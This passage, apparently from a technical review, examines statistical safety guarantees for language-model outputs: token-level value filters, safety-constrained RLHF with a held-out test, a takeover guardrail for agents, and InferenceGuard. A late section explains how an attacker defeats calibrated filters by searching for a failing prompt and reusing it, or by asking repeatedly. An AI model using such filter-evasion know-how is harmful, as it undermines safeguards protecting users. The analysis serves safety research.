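| 5% | 83.2% | 83.0% | 50.0% | 0.5% |
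| 25% | 63.6% | 89.5% | 47.5% | 1.5% |
| 45% | 44.2% | 93.5% | 45.0% | 4.5% |
| 65% | 31.4% | 96.0% | 43.0% | 9.5% |
| 85% | 12.8% | 96.0% | 42.0% | 68.0% |

At α = 5% the filter changed about 17% of the responses. At most about 4% of all responses were changed needlessly, so the other 13% would have been unsafe. That is roughly four fifths of all the unsafe responses, though the calculation is rough because the columns come from different numbers of prompts. The network therefore detected most of the unsafe responses, but the share of harmless responses did not rise because the threshold was so low that the replacement text was usually unsafe too.

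Higher thresholds worked better. At α = 65%, unsafe responses fell from 16% to 4%, but the filter rewrote more than two thirds of all responses. The measured loss of helpfulness is exaggerated because the judge counted refusals to help with crimes as unhelpful.

The last row also shows dead ends. The fallback rate was about 70% whether the filter drew 10 candidates or 80. If each draw had even a 10% chance of producing a passing token, 10 draws would all fail 35% of the time and 80 draws almost never. Since the rate barely changed, there were probably hardly any passing tokens to find in most of these cases.

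Interventions can also do harm. In one published example, the unfiltered model declined to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. The filter interrupted the refusal, and the new continuation began to describe the device. All the "harmless" figures depend on the judge, an 8-billion-parameter language model whose judgments matched the researchers' on 91% of 280 test cases. The judge also provided the training labels, so any kind of harm it fails to detect would go unnoticed in both training and evaluation.

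### Errors near the threshold

Most related methods multiply each token's probability by exp(λV), which makes safer tokens more likely but rejects none. Errors in V̂ therefore affect every token. With λ = 10 and errors of up to 0.1, as much as 46% of the probability can move to the wrong tokens. An error changes a filter's decision only if it moves a token's estimated value across the threshold. If 80% of the probability is on tokens that should pass, and 5% is on tokens within 0.1 of the threshold on either side, errors of the same size can move at most 6% of the probability. But if all the passing tokens are that close to the threshold, an unlucky set of errors can exclude them all.

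Einbinder and colleagues also prove that, under one pattern of errors, the filter chooses safer tokens than the reweighting does. But the comparison is uneven, because every token must reach c under the filter, while only the average must under the reweighting. The filter would be ahead even without errors. In one of their simulations, its lead shrank from 0.24 to 0.19 as the errors grew from 0.05 to 0.20.

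They then added random noise to V̂ at every token. With noise twice as large as the normal variation of V̂ along a response, the share of harmless responses went from 93.5% to 94.5% on HH-RLHF and from 93.5% to 87.5% on another data set. The filter beat a reweighting method in 14 of 15 comparisons. But fresh noise at each token partly cancels over a long response. A network that doesn't recognise some kind of harm makes the same mistake at every token, so this test is weak evidence about such mistakes.

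### Testing the whole model before release

Engineers can also test the model as a whole instead of checking tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier et al., 2025) does this for a standard way of training chat models. People compare pairs of responses, and their choices are used to train a reward model to predict which responses are more helpful and a cost model to predict which are more harmful. The language model is then trained to get a high reward while keeping its average cost under a limit τ.

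They divide the prompts into two sets before training. On the first set, the model trains against a deliberately pessimistic limit, in which the average cost plus a multiple of its standard deviation has to stay below τ. The second set is for a single test at the end. The model passes if

average cost + t × (standard deviation)/√m ≤ τ,

where m is the number of test responses and t is about 1.64 for 95% confidence. If it fails, the algorithm returns no model. With 4,000 test responses and a standard deviation of 10, the added term is 0.26, so the measured average has to be at least 0.26 below the limit. This is the tightened threshold again, applied to a policy instead of an action.

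Training never uses the test prompts, which avoids the selection effect. If the average cost is approximately normally distributed, the algorithm releases a model over the limit with probability at most δ. If costs are bounded, Hoeffding's inequality makes the normality assumption unnecessary.

In 30 trials with δ = 0.1, the algorithm never released a model over the limit. At 95% confidence, that result is compatible with a failure rate of up to 9.5%, which is just low enough to support the claim that the rate is at most 10%. In another experiment, with one run for each of five limits, the new method met all five, while Safe RLHF, which it builds on, missed the two strictest. GPT-4 compared the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts and rated the new method's response more harmless on 46 and less harmless on 29.

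The guarantee covers only the average cost assigned by the cost model, so the average can stay within the limit even if a few responses are very harmful. It is also unclear what the limit means. The cost model learns from comparisons, and adding 5 to every cost would leave all the comparisons unchanged, so the training does not determine how much harm a cost of zero represents. Safe RLHF has extra training terms that tie zero to the boundary between harmful and harmless responses, but Chittepu and colleagues leave them out. To use τ = 0 as a safety limit, engineers would first have to check it against responses that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

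### Guardrails for agents

A chat model can usually refuse, which gives it a simple fallback policy, but refusing may not be safe for an agent that controls something. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, give the example of an agent that refuses to steer a car heading for an obstacle. They therefore train a guardrail that detects danger and takes over control.

Their guardrail is a small language model that reads a text description of the situation. It learns a safety margin value from simulation, using the discounted recursion of Fisac and colleagues. The margin is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in a driving task, and the user's budget minus the cart total in a shopping task. If the agent's proposed action has a value of zero or less, the guardrail substitutes an action of its own. The same guardrail can protect different agents because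 it needs only their proposed actions.

When the guardrail did all the driving, it reached the goal in 77% of runs and failed in 19%. A version given the exact positions reached it in 85% and failed in 13%. GPT-5, with minimal reasoning and no training for the task, reached it in 40%. In the shopping task, the guardrail kept seven of eight carts within the budget, compared with five for the model it started from. However, GPT-4o also kept seven within the budget without training for the task.

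The guardrail's error rates are the most relevant result for setting a threshold. It correctly classified 99% of the actions after which its fallback policy could keep the car safe, but it would have allowed 44% of the actions after which the fallback failed. Pandya and colleagues conclude that the learned value overestimates the fallback policy's ability to recover.

The value agreed almost perfectly with the ideal guardrail on whether a safe way out existed. But a safety margin value is defined for the best possible steering from the next step on, and the learned fallback steers less well than that. Raising the threshold would help if the actions after which the fallback fails have lower values than the others. Engineers can check this by running the fallback from held-out states. They could also learn the value of the actual fallback policy instead of the ideal one.

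A monitor trained only to predict a collision in the next step handed over too late, so it hardly improved the success rate even with a good recovery policy. Training a monitor to predict further ahead requires a simulator that shows the eventual consequences, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks have no such simulator.

### "Almost surely" safe responses

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) claims a much stronger guarantee, that responses are safe with probability approaching one. Each token has a safety cost of zero or more, and each response has a budget for these costs. As in the method of Kwon and colleagues, the state includes the remaining budget. If the budget runs out, the cost of the response becomes infinite.

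A policy that exceeds the budget with any positive probability has an infinite expected cost. An optimal policy with a finite expected cost therefore stays within the budget with probability one.

This is correct, but it assumes that someone has found the optimal policy. The algorithm used in practice, InferenceGuard, samples several continuations and keeps those that a learned critic rates highest. The critic is trained on the ordinary model's responses, although the search favours different ones. A continuation also counts as safe if its predicted chance of staying within the budget is above 50%, which is much weaker than "almost surely". The theorem doesn't account for the critic's errors.

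In tests of InferenceGuard, 100% of responses stayed within the budget for a model that already had safety training, but only 91% did for a model without it. The other 9% exceeded the budget because of the difference between the optimal policy and the algorithm. InferenceGuard scores finished candidates with the cost model itself, so it should exceed the budget only when every candidate does. It could return a stock refusal in those cases, provided the cost model gives the refusal a low enough cost.

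### Prompts chosen to defeat the filter

All the statistical guarantees for chat models assume that future prompts resemble the ones in the tests. An attacker breaks this assumption by choosing prompts that the filter gets wrong. Suppose engineers have confirmed on a large random sample that a filter fails on one ordinary prompt in 1,000. The attacker tries variations until the filter fails on one, then uses that one every time. The failure rate on the attacker's prompts is now 100%, though the engineers' figure is still correct for ordinary prompts.

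Conformal calibration fails here because the attacker's prompt is not exchangeable with the calibration prompts. The attacker waited until the engineers had fixed the filter, then picked a prompt that the filter misjudges. Using the density ratio gives no useful bound either. The failing prompts make up 0.1% of the data and all of the attack, so the ratio C is 1,000, and multiplying the failure rate of 0.001 by C gives a bound of 1. If a better filter fails on only one prompt in a million, C rises to a million and the bound is still 1. The attacker does need more attempts to find a failure in the better filter, but the calibration doesn't measure this benefit.

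Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that users may rephrase their prompts to escape detection, and restrict their guarantee to a fixed mix of prompts. Ji and colleagues leave jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) to future work. Engineers can calibrate on a collection of known attacks, but the guarantee then applies to further attacks from the same source, not to someone who experiments with the finished filter. An adaptive margin like that of Huriot and colleagues does not require exchangeability, but it tightens only after an attack has succeeded and someone has noticed.

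A uniform bound on the estimation error would hold for every prompt, including an attacker's. A bound on the average error does not guarantee this. But because a uniform bound must cover every prompt, samples of text alone cannot establish a small one.

Even a valid floor for each response gives less protection than it seems to against someone who can ask repeatedly. If each response independently has a 1% chance of being unsafe, 300 attempts produce at least one unsafe response 95% of the time. The engineers then have to limit the number of attempts or divide the allowed risk among them, as they did for the steps of a delivery.

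### Choosing among many answers

A milder form of this problem arises without an attacker, when a system samples N answers and returns the one with the best score. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are unsafe but pass the filter, and the reward model scores them above all others. A system that samples one answer returns such an answer 1% of the time. With 100 samples, there is a 63% chance that at least one such answer appears and the system returns it.

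The problem is milder when choosing the best of N samples, because the model still generates the candidates and the engineers know N. Choosing one of N samples can make any particular answer at most N times as likely as before, so C is at most N, a limit that does not apply to an attacker. If the risk for a single answer is 0.0005, the best of 100 has a risk of at most 0.05.

The cap on the ratio grows quickly if the system selects repeatedly while it writes. Choosing the best of ten continuations at each of 20 stages allows a ratio of up to 10²⁰. The engineers can still get a useful guarantee by calibrating the whole procedure. For each held-out prompt, they let the system sample and choose as it will in use, and they judge only the answer it returns. If the held-out prompts are exchangeable with later prompts, the answers are exchangeable too. The engineers need to run new tests if they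 change N.

Value-filtered decoding normally takes the first token that passes, so it does not favour passing tokens with a higher V̂. Its fallback takes the token with the highest V̂, which makes it the step most likely to pick a token because of an error in V̂.
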